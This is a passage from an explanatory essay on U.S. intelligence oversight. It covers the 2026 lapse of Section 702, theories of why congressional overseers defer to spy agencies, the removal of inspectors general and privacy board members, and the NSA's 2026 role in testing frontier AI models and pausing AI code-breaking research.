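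Congress passed a ten-day extension and then one of about six weeks. Wyden objected to the second, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that he dropped his objection once the committee's leaders promised to request publication of the FISA court's classified March ruling. The administration then ignored their request, as 42 Democrats complained in a June letter posted by Demand Progress (2026).

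A personnel decision did more to stop the renewal than the court's findings did. The leading Democrats on the intelligence committees said they had the votes for a three-year extension, but the deal collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official who had pushed for investigations of the president's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence. On June 11 the House rejected even a three-week extension by 198 to 218, according to The Washington Times (2026). All but seven of the Democrats who voted opposed it, as did nineteen Republicans worried about spying on Americans.

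The law expired the next day, but collection continued under the FISA court's March approval. According to the Congressional Research Service, existing orders to companies also outlast the law, as does the companies' protection from lawsuits. In 2008 the court had enforced orders issued under an earlier surveillance law after that law expired. Companies that refuse to comply now risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026). Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) noted in July that no court had yet tested whether the orders survive this lapse. By then the urgency had gone, and Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, called the program "sort of dark, it's not really dark".

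Congress wrote this transition rule itself, so nobody tricked it. But the rule weakens ordinary members' best tool, which is refusing to renew a law. They cannot question the NSA in secret as the committee leaders can, and their refusal may now take most of a year to have any effect. The Biden administration had also obtained a new court approval before Congress voted in April 2024, and the ACLU protested then that surveillance could continue even if Congress declined to renew the law.

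Six days before the lapse, Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the administration asking it to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Both senators helped supervise surveillance, and they were inviting the president to replace a law that their colleagues might not pass.

### The defense bill

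In November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA's director asked Congress in a letter to restore Section 702 and warned that delay would put lives at risk. Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers of the Congress that takes office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defense authorization bill before then. Members rarely vote against that bill, so they would have little chance to reject the surveillance power separately.

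Jim Himes, a Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, also wants Congress to act before January, because "it's going to be a very different 702" that passes next year. He may well believe that limits on the program would be dangerous, but he is arguing for haste because his own party's gains make the next Congress more likely to impose them.

On November 12, more than 25 civil society groups urged Congress not to add the renewal of Section 702 to the defense bill. They said that doing so without a proper debate and vote would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure." Some privacy groups want Congress to wait until 2027, and the court's approval would allow a delay until about March 17 of that year. As of November 18, House and Senate negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include the renewal.

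If they do include it, members will again vote on a surveillance law while the latest ruling on how agencies use it remains secret. The Justice Department gave Congress that ruling in April, according to the letter Wyden read into the record, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026). Members who have read the ruling cannot describe it to their constituents.

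## Why overseers defer, and when they do not

Leaders of the intelligence committees have usually voted the way the agencies they supervise wanted. But the Senate committee produced its study of CIA interrogations over the agency's objections, so an explanation of why overseers defer must also account for cases like this one.

### Little reward at election time

Members of Congress want to be re-elected, and supervising intelligence agencies does little to help them do so. In 2011 the political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that Congress has weakened its own oversight and that executive secrecy is only part of the problem. She interviewed more than 80 intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, nearly all of whom thought oversight was bad and getting worse.

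She also compared the intelligence committees with others. She counted the hearings that 15 House and Senate committees held in 1985, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005, and the intelligence committees held the fewest in every year but one. She compared the legislation of four Senate committees over two decades and used official directories to compare members' experience.

| Measure | Intelligence committee | Other committees |
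|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005, open and closed | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77; Oversight 91; Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Bills a year in the Senate, 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118; Banking 161; Commerce 241 |
| Senate members with ten years or more on the committee | 15% | Armed Services 30%; Banking 31% |
| House members with ten years or more on the committee | 5% | Banking 23%; Armed Services 32% |

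The counts of hearings and bills are crude measures of oversight. An intelligence committee supervises fewer agencies than the Commerce Committee and has one main bill a year, so it would consider fewer bills even if it were diligent. Zegart acknowledges that nobody can count staff phone calls or the plans an agency drops because it fears a hearing.

Lawmakers' inexperience is more worrying because secret programs take a long time to learn. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee, thought senators spent half of their eight years on it learning the basics. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked for an intelligence agency, while about a third of armed services committee members have typically had military experience.

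Congress imposed some of this inexperience on itself. The House still limits how long most members can serve on its intelligence committee, and the Senate did so until 2005. Zegart doubts that the limits are meant to keep members from growing too close to the agencies, because Congress never set them for the armed services committees, which presumably face the same danger. She thinks members like the limits because the limits let them move on to committees where they can do more for their voters. Michael Hayden told her that intelligence committee work brings home no roads or bridges, and called it "an act of patriotism".

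The committees' lack of budget power has a similar cause. The Senate intelligence committee voted twice, with bipartisan support, to kill a spy satellite program whose cost had reportedly risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, but the appropriators kept funding it. Kit Bond, the committee's vice chairman, said the responsible appropriations subcommittee usually got through the entire intelligence bill in "about twenty minutes". A proposal to give the intelligence committees control of the money failed in the Senate by 73 to 24. The only appropriator who voted for it also sat on the intelligence committee. Outside commissions called the system "dysfunctional" in 2004, 2010 and 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Congress kept most of it.

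In the satellite case, the intelligence committee examined the program, objected and lost, so it did not really defer. Zegart's account is therefore partly about powerlessness, though of a kind Congress could fix itself.

Her theory explains why oversight is weak on average better than it explains the exceptions. The electoral rewards for overseeing intelligence were about as poor when Dianne Feinstein's committee investigated the CIA as when Pat Roberts's committee declined to. Elections also cannot explain why FISA court judges, who have life tenure, kept renewing programs in which agencies had broken their orders.

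### The complaints that never arrive

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes "police-patrol" oversight, in which Congress regularly inspects an agency's work, from "fire-alarm" oversight, in which it relies on complaints. In a fire-alarm system, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine what agencies do, report violations and seek a remedy. This takes legislators less time and effort because other people look for the violations. A committee that seems inactive may therefore be relying on an effective alarm system rather than neglecting its job.

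This works reasonably well when people can see what the government is doing to them. If the Forest Service closes land to loggers, they will notice and call their representative. But someone whose phone records the NSA has copied doesn't know there is anything to complain about, and the phone company may be under orders to keep quiet.

The courts have similar trouble hearing complaints. In February 2013, less than four months before Edward Snowden's disclosures began, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge that journalists, lawyers and human rights advocates had brought against the 2008 surveillance law. It called their fears "too speculative" because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. Glennon (2014) points out in *National Security and Double Government* that nobody could have shown this, because the surveillance was secret.

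There are also few organized groups to alert Congress to problems. Zegart found that only 1,101 of the 25,189 groups in a national directory dealt with foreign policy, and intelligence attracts even less interest. Some groups, such as the ACLU, watch the agencies closely, but they mostly learn about secret programs after a leak. Congress therefore has to rely on regular inspections of the agencies, for which members get very little credit.

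### Attention after scandals

Loch Johnson is a political scientist who worked for Frank Church's investigation in 1975. In *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003), he found that Congress had investigated the agencies intensely for a total of roughly three years in the 28 since then. Press exposés, intelligence failures, the discovery of a Russian mole in the CIA and the attacks of September 11 prompted these investigations. The rest of the time, oversight depended on a few motivated members.

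Johnson's later book, *Spy Watching*, developed this into a "shock theory". Slick (2018), a former CIA officer, describes the sequence in his review, *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*. After a scandal or failure gets heavy press coverage, Congress investigates and may pass new rules. Its committees then inspect the agencies closely until members turn to other subjects, and supervision lapses until the next scandal. The theory fits some cases better than others. Slick notes Johnson's admission that Snowden's leaks filled front pages for months but produced only a modest response from Congress, though that response did end the bulk collection of phone records.

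The theory describes the pattern better than it shows that congressional attention changes what agencies do. Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, tested whether such attention affected covert attempts to change foreign governments. They used software to estimate the share of floor speeches each year that dealt with intelligence oversight, then compared it with the operations the United States started from 1947 to 1989. In their model, a new operation was less than a third as likely in a year of high attention as in a year of low attention. Whether the president's party controlled Congress made no clear difference.

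This correlation could have other causes. Attention peaked in the mid-1970s, when the Vietnam War had made many Americans wary of intervening abroad, and that wariness could have reduced covert action by itself. But Nedal and Schramm also found records of officials privately worrying about Congress. In mid-1975, months before Congress banned covert military aid to factions in Angola, CIA director William Colby wanted to send money instead of weapons to "keep Congress off our backs". That September he told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that they had to "tip-toe through the tulips with Congress". The administration intervened anyway, but more cautiously than Kissinger wanted.

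This is good evidence that Congress can restrain an agency without passing a law, though it may apply less to domestic surveillance. A speech can ruin a covert operation by making it public, but Section 702 has survived years of public argument.

Individual overseers also become less deferential, often after an agency has offended or deceived them. Edward Boland, the first chairman of the House intelligence committee, tried to restrain aggressive colleagues until he clashed with CIA director William Casey over Nicaragua. He then wrote the laws that restricted aid to the contras. Casey's vague briefings had a similar effect on Barry Goldwater. Richard Shelby did little at first as a Senate overseer, according to a senior aide, but became a fierce critic after the CIA's director failed to invite him to a ceremony renaming the agency's headquarters. Personal grievances like Shelby's are a poor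 basis for oversight, but the other two cases suggest that an agency caught being evasive is very likely to lose a friendly overseer.

### Depending on the agencies for facts

The Senate committee had about 30 staff to supervise agencies with tens of thousands of employees. A former deputy staff director explained in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* that the staff could not have done useful work without the agencies' cooperation. The committee earned that cooperation partly by hiring experts, most of whom had worked for the agencies. The agencies also had reason to cooperate because the committee could defend them against criticism in the press.

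He thinks this arrangement worked very well in the late 1980s, and it probably did get staff better information. But a committee that depends on goodwill has reason to avoid the questions most likely to lose it. Former agency employees know where to look for problems, though they may also share their old colleagues' assumptions.

Congress could have used its own auditors, at the Government Accountability Office, to reduce this dependence. The agencies and the Justice Department resisted this for decades. In 2008 about a thousand of the office's employees had top secret clearances, but only 73 had the extra clearance needed for the most sensitive intelligence. A 2010 law left the auditors' role up to the Director of National Intelligence.

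Agencies may also investigate their overseers. In 2002 the congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks let the FBI investigate it over leaks while it was examining the FBI's failures. In December 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the department had secretly obtained phone and email records of two members of Congress and 43 staffers, some of them from the House intelligence committee. According to Demand Progress' *DOJ Spying on Congress, House Intel Failures Show Need for Surveillance Reform* (2024), Mike Turner, who then chaired that committee, called this "a grave constitutional violation". Nobody has shown that obtaining the records changed how the committee behaved, but some staffers probably became more careful about whom they called.

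Overseers' dependence on the agencies for facts explains more of their deference than elections can, because it applies to judges as well as legislators. It also fits several cases in which overseers did not defer. Feinstein's staff had the CIA's own files, and Jack Goldsmith, the Justice Department lawyer who challenged the NSA's warrantless surveillance program in 2004, had the program's legal opinions. But access to facts isn't enough if an overseer doesn't want them, as Senator Richard Russell showed during the Cold War.

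### Do permanent officials hold the real power?

Michael Glennon, a law professor who once advised the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, goes further, arguing that overseers defer because they no longer control national security policy. He borrows from Walter Bagehot, who wrote in 1867 that Britain had "dignified" institutions such as the monarchy, which impressed the public, and "efficient" ones such as the cabinet, which governed. Glennon argues that Congress, the courts and even the presidency have become America's dignified institutions, and that the efficient one is a network of several hundred senior officials in the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies.

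In the Tufts Now interview *Shadow Government* (2014), Michael Glennon described national security officials as a group "with no leader and no formal structure", and he does not claim that they plotted to take power. Legislators defer to them partly because the officials work on security full time, while legislators have to know something about taxes, health care and hundreds of other subjects. The officials draft many of the bills that members introduce and wait outside the House and Senate chambers to supply arguments during debates. Members also fear blame. Hardly anyone loses an election for leaving a surveillance program alone, but if a terrorist attack followed a vote to restrict one, voters would hear who had voted for the restriction.

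Glennon's main evidence is that President Obama kept most of the counterterrorism policies he had criticized as a candidate. Glennon names 16 senior officials who served under both Bush and Obama. Goldsmith had predicted this continuity in 2008, but for almost the opposite reason. According to Harvard Law School's *A Harmonious System of Mutual Frustration*, he expected the next president to keep the policies because Bush had already revised many of them to satisfy critics in Congress and the courts.

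In *Power and Constraint*, Goldsmith (2012) argued that thousands of barely visible legal and political constraints had made the presidency more accountable than ever, even as its powers grew. He credited congressional committees, government lawyers, courts and the press. The Kirkus review of the book also lists inspectors general and human rights activists, and notes that Goldsmith calls the arrangement a "presidential synopticon", in which many people watch one powerful office.

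Goldsmith better explains why Obama changed so little. By 2009 the last parts of the NSA's warrantless program had moved under court orders or a new law, and the CIA no longer held any prisoners. But legal approval didn't always reduce surveillance, since the FISA court's orders let the NSA keep collecting nearly everyone's phone records.

A more serious weakness of Glennon's theory is that little could disprove it. When courts rule against the security agencies, he says the occasional defeat helps "preserve the façade". He also relies on the FISA court's approval rate, which would be high whether the court was strict or lenient. And he underrates presidents' power. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* objects that the White House led policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba, and Bush's White House did much the same with warrantless surveillance. The Cato Institute's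 *National Security and the Image of Public Harmony* presents Glennon's later view that the public harmony between elected officials and the security bureaucracy collapsed in the Trump years.

Goldsmith wrote that the intelligence committees, or some of their members, know about everything significant that the agencies do. Glennon replies that his own experience in the Senate taught him otherwise. Even if Goldsmith is right, telling a few members does not give them the means to act. *An Insufficiently Accountable Presidency*, a law review reply to Goldsmith's book, calls his idea of accountability thin because senior officials faced no consequences for torture or for sending prisoners abroad for interrogation.

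Goldsmith is right that the executive branch faced real constraints after 2001, but the most effective early ones came from people inside it who could read the files. Congress and the public mostly acted after leaks. The system he describes is therefore more fragile than it looked in 2012, because a president can fire many of those insiders.

### What would prove capture

Legislators may vote with an agency because it has captured them, but also because they agree with it, fear blame for the next attack, or are too weak to object, so their votes cannot prove capture. Better evidence would be that a legislator became more favorable to an agency after joining the committee that oversees it, while similar colleagues who did not join kept the same views. An overseer would also be suspect if they hid the agency's mistakes from colleagues, received a job or other favor in return for support, or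 protected a program for the agency's sake while privately thinking it harmed the public.

Other explanations for deference predict different behavior. A member who defers because they agree with an agency probably held similar views before joining the committee and can explain them after looking at the evidence. One who fears blame will probably be more critical in private, or when the danger seems distant. A weak overseer is likely to object more once given a lawyer, a document or a vote that counts.

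The leaders of the House intelligence committee sided with the agencies in all five surveillance votes from 2013 to 2024, but they could easily have done so out of agreement rather than deference. Party leaders choose the committee's members, and people who admire intelligence work are more likely to want the job. Zegart measured how long members served but not whether service changed their views.

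Johnson notes that Porter Goss, who chaired the House committee, was more critical under President Clinton than under Bush. Party loyalty explains that change better than capture does. Goss might seem a likely case of capture because he was a former CIA officer who later ran the CIA, and one critic called him an "unrelenting cheerleader" for the agencies, but Johnson also notes that his committee's reports were often hard-hitting.

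Other cases are even harder to explain as capture. Boland and Goldwater became more critical of the CIA as they learned more about it. Feinstein defended bulk phone collection in 2013 while fighting the CIA over interrogation, which suggests she judged the programs separately. Ron Wyden joined the Senate committee in 2001 and has remained one of the agencies' most persistent critics.

Capture has not been proven in any case examined so far. Roberts and Mike Rogers come closest, because both protected a program from scrutiny. Roberts gave the CIA reasons not to investigate its interrogations, and Rogers's committee kept a paper about bulk collection from other House members. But there is no public evidence that either man put an agency's interests ahead of what he thought was good for the country.

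Friendly oversight is also common elsewhere in Congress. Johnson cites the political scientist Joel Aberbach's finding that most congressional oversight takes place in a general context of advocacy for the programs. For example, members from Iowa usually support farm programs. The difference from intelligence is that opponents of farm subsidies can read the budget and argue against the subsidies.

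Fear of blame probably explains more of the deference after 2001. Johnson called the period from 2002 an "Era of Congressional Acquiescence", in which oversight came to mean rallying behind the agencies. But legislators rarely admit that fear decided their vote, so even this explanation relies more on timing and incentives than on direct evidence.

### What overseers can do once they know

The intelligence committees cannot veto a secret program. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto", which had let Congress block executive decisions without passing a bill that the president could veto. Glennon recounts that a later proposal to let the Senate intelligence committee approve or reject covert actions failed because of that ruling. Overseers have other powers but have seldom used them publicly against an agency.

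| Power | Public examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off money | Angola (1975–76); the contras (1984); Total Information Awareness (2003) | Usually needs majorities in both chambers, and officials may find other money |
| Hold up nominees | Anthony Lake withdrew as nominee for CIA director in 1997; Hayden's nomination in 2006 led the White House to brief the full committees | Senate only; presidents can appoint acting officials |
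| Subpoena | A House committee recommended holding Kissinger in contempt in 1975 for withholding documents on covert action | The executive branch can refuse and usually controls prosecution |
| Vote to publish secrets | The Senate had never overruled a president in the first three decades of its committee | Needs the full Senate if the president objects |
| Speak on the floor | Jay Rockefeller on the satellite program (2004); Wyden and Mark Udall on phone records (2011); Feinstein on the CIA's search (2014) | Members fear losing access to secrets |

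Cutting off money has had the clearest results, but it can also push a determined White House into evasion. When Congress banned aid to the contras, staff at Reagan's National Security Council arranged private funding and told the intelligence committees they had not. Lee Hamilton, a conscientious chairman of the House committee, believed them. Johnson advises later overseers to put suspects under oath and still check what they say.

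A member can give a floor speech without majority support, so it is the easiest power to use alone. In 2004 Rockefeller told the Senate that a major program was "totally unjustified and very wasteful and dangerous to national security", without saying what it was. The press soon reported that it was a satellite. But such speeches are rare, and Wyden and Udall's warnings about the Patriot Act did not stop its renewal.

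These public examples may understate the committees' influence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay says that the CIA almost always drops or greatly changes a covert action if the committees express strong reservations. Its author is a former committee official who would have seen some of these exchanges, but he gives no count, and his old job gave him good reason to think well of the process. A congressional aide told Zegart that two of three satellite programs the Senate had opposed had ended, though later than they should have.

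If overseers rarely use a power in public, the threat of using it may be working, or nobody may be making the threat. Colby's worries about Congress are evidence that threats can work. But overseers did not request legal opinions during the NSA's warrantless program, which suggests that they also leave even simple powers unused.

### Removing the overseer

Removing an overseer is different from acquiescence because the overseer never gets to decide whether to object. It is also different from evasion, since the agency doesn't have to deceive the overseer and the public may know exactly what happened. Stricter reporting rules don't help if the person who would have read the reports has been removed.

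On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. They included Robert Storch at the Defense Department, who had earlier been the NSA's inspector general. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, and Trump gave neither. That September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, but she refused to reinstate the eight who had sued because Trump could give the required notice and dismiss them again.

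Three days after those dismissals, Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one member, two short of the quorum the board needs to open new investigations or issue official reports. Congress lost one of its few independent sources on whether surveillance programs work, a board that had challenged official claims about bulk phone collection.

Two of the three sued, and the case went to Judge Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's false reports while serving on the FISA court in 2009. In May 2025 he ruled the removals illegal, reasoning that the board could not provide the independent oversight Congress wanted if the president could fire its members at will. An appeals court suspended his order that July.

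On January 15, 2025, House Speaker Mike Johnson removed Turner, the chairman of the House intelligence committee, and soon gave the post to Rick Crawford of Arkansas. No court could help Turner, because the Speaker chooses that committee's members. Turner told CBS News that Johnson had cited "concerns from Mar-a-Lago", Trump's home in Florida. Johnson said the decision was his own.

Turner was close to the agencies, and his committee had led the effort to expand Section 702 in 2024. But he had also strongly supported aid to Ukraine and sometimes disagreed with Trump. If his account is right, even a chair close to the agencies needed the president's approval to keep his job. A Speaker can replace a committee chair immediately and without giving a reason, whereas dismissing an inspector general requires notice to Congress.

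## Intelligence agencies and frontier AI in 2026: who is told and who can refuse

On June 2, 2026, Trump gave the NSA a central role in testing frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems, built by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose inspector general Trump had dismissed about 16 months earlier. By December the NSA had reportedly asked those companies to pause some of their research, and the Director of National Intelligence was coordinating AI policy across the government.

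Intelligence agencies' work on frontier AI in 2026 involves testing and coordination. The agencies test some of the companies' models and use some of them. Congress and the public cannot see the tests and depend on the agencies for facts about them. A government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, exists only in proposals.

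### The June order, step by step

Most of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. Its third section sets up the testing:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how capable a model is at cyber operations.
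2. The NSA's director, after consulting CISA's director and White House advisers, determines the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

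The order is not entirely clear about how much the NSA's director decides alone. The director clearly sets the threshold, and the order can also be read as giving the director the final decision on each model. On either reading, the order does not let anyone outside the executive branch check the decision.

Developers do not have to take part. The order does not authorize any requirement that companies get a government license or permit before releasing a model. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers declined, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks.

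Earlier drafts of the executive order were stricter than the signed version. A rejected draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote in a letter that another May draft would have made a 60-day government evaluation mandatory and let officials block a model they considered too dangerous. Citing press reports, the senators wrote that the administration weakened the plan after technology executives complained (letter described in 李, *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, in Chinese).

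Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, questioned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at a Senate Finance Committee hearing on June 3, and Bessent denied that the order had been scaled back. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety". Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 does seem to be a reduction, though a shorter review may well be the better policy.

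### How voluntary the testing is

On June 5 Trump signed a memorandum to the national security agencies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that it called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and for protecting the companies' models and data centers from foreign adversaries. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump directed the agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA's AI Security Center, the Director of National Intelligence, and others were to help companies with security, possibly including joint testing and research.

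The NSA tests the models and is also a customer for them. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* relays an Axios report, based on two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited that model to about 40 organizations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. Meanwhile, the Defense Department was trying to block Anthropic as a supplier, calling it a security risk. Using a model is a good way to learn what it can do, but it may also give the NSA a reason to want capabilities that a stricter tester would restrict.

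In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). This goal is much broader than testing the models that developers choose to submit.

The administration has also used compulsion outside the order, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service noted. Other developers know this when they consider skipping the voluntary review. A developer may cooperate because it agrees with the NSA, wants government contracts or fears harsher treatment if it refuses, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

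### The task force under the intelligence director

On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

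Clayton's new job extends well beyond intelligence to leading discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which would end in mid-February 2027. It also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). A report from outside the NSA could give Congress something to compare with the agency's claims, but these advisers also serve the president.

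The main civilian alternative to the NSA is an AI testing center in the Commerce Department. That department's standards agency, NIST, had earlier agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their major models before and after release. In November, unnamed sources told the AP that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). If the sources are right, the civilian testers, the task force and the NSA all answer to the same few people around the president.

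### The pause in code-breaking research

The clearest example of the NSA's influence over the companies became public in early December. On December 2 the agency urged organizations to upgrade their encryption immediately, following private warnings from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Four days later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026, Axios) reported that at least three companies had told the government their models were advancing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

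VandeHei also wrote that the NSA "occasionally slows" unreleased models, that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several", and that this was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He did not name a source for any of these claims, or say which models were involved, who made the decisions or what law they relied on.

A Reuters report the next day, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two unnamed people. They said that Anthropic had been holding back such research since October and that Google's had almost stopped in November. The NSA was considering further rules that would require researchers to have security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see any important code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

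The evidence for the pause is fairly strong. Several news organizations reported it, and OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly on December 5 that they were restricting customers' ability to find weaknesses in widely used encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also defended the government's right to decide how such research proceeds. The claim about rejected models has less support. The suspension of Anthropic's model shows that the administration was willing to do something similar at least once, but the only evidence for the "several" others is VandeHei's unsourced sentence.

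The pause also goes further than the June order, which provides for testing finished or nearly finished models but not for asking a company to stop investigating a subject. The NSA can make such a request without any special power, but it would need one to punish a company for refusing.

### Expertise, secrecy and a standard that nobody else checks

There is a good case for involving the NSA. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack top models as an enemy would and to handle a sudden encryption crisis. That may underrate the Commerce Department's testers, but no civilian agency has as much experience breaking codes. Intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the companies' research and use it to break encryption. That is a reason to keep some findings secret until people have upgraded their systems.

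Classifying the benchmark is also easy to justify, because publishing the tests could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold and would show foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA most.

These arguments support hiding the test questions and unfixed flaws better than they support hiding the rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalized the framework for voluntary testing in August but had not published it by September 10. It was still secret in early October. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read it, while open-source developers had largely been left out. More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).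 Publishing how long a review lasts, or what happens when a model fails, would surely not reveal how to pass the test.

A separate problem is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. If the agency set the threshold in the wrong place or misread a result, nobody else would have the evidence to correct it. Liu also objects that there are no public criteria for choosing which companies become trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether the government chose them fairly.

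She proposes that federally funded research centers such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluation standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centers' assessments would provide some of the independent technical checking that FISA court judges lacked when the NSA misdescribed its own systems. The centers are independent of the AI companies, but they already have contracts with the Defense Department and so are not independent of it. They would probably catch a technical mistake, but might be less willing to challenge a decision the department cared about.

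The NSA's proposed first look at code-breaking results would create another conflict of interest, because the agency itself breaks codes. A flaw that threatens American banks may also let the NSA read a foreign government's messages, so it could be tempted to delay a repair. The December warning is evidence against the worst version of this suspicion, because the NSA issued it sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei.

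Other critics think the restrictions will fail. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind. Altman answered that encryption is a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. Who is right depends partly on how long the pause lasts, which the companies and the NSA are deciding in private.

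### What overseers have been told

The companies knew about the encryption problem first and, according to VandeHei, had been discussing it privately with the administration since the summer. The public learned of it in December. No public source identifies a congressional committee that the NSA briefed on its model testing or on the pause, although classified briefings may have occurred.

On August 4, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York demanded to know what standards the administration uses to restrict a model and what legal powers it relies on. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Gillibrand and Warner both sit on the intelligence committee, and they may not have known the answers. But they may also have heard some of them in secret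 and wanted a version they could discuss in public, so the letter does not prove that the NSA had kept its committee uninformed.

It is also unclear whether the law requires the NSA to tell the intelligence committees. Executive Order 14409 requires no report to Congress. The general duty to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" covers intelligence activities, and the NSA could argue that checking a company's model for hacking ability is cybersecurity work instead. The committees could reply that an intelligence agency is doing the testing, that it uses such models itself, and that what it learns may help it break codes. They have the better argument, at least for the code-breaking research. But the NSA would be the first to judge whether its work was significant enough to report.

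The stricter rules for covert action almost certainly do not apply to tests of an American company's product. Much of the task force's work, such as economic policy, is not intelligence by any definition. The intelligence committees can still ask Clayton about that work, but they can rely less on the reporting law.

The official account is hard to verify while the framework is secret. The administration has described the system as voluntary, which matches the text of the order. If the administration has also rejected several models, that description is seriously incomplete. Whether this amounts to evasion depends on what the committees heard in private, and no record of that is public.

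### Who can refuse

No court has a role comparable to the FISA court's. The June order gives judges no part in setting the threshold, designating a model or restricting its release, and the FISA court's own authority covers surveillance. The order also includes a standard clause stating that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

A company that the government forces to act can still go to the ordinary courts, and the Defense Department has already had to defend its treatment of Anthropic in court filings. But a company that agrees to an informal request has no order to challenge, and it would risk losing the NSA as a customer if it sued. Under FISA, the government has to ask a court for permission, but here no judge will hear anything unless a company sues.

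The companies can refuse in principle, and as a group they have considerable leverage because the government needs their models. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. But the companies have their own interests, and protecting the public from a bad NSA decision is not their job. A developer might accept a secret restriction that is a small burden for it but a much larger one for a smaller rival.

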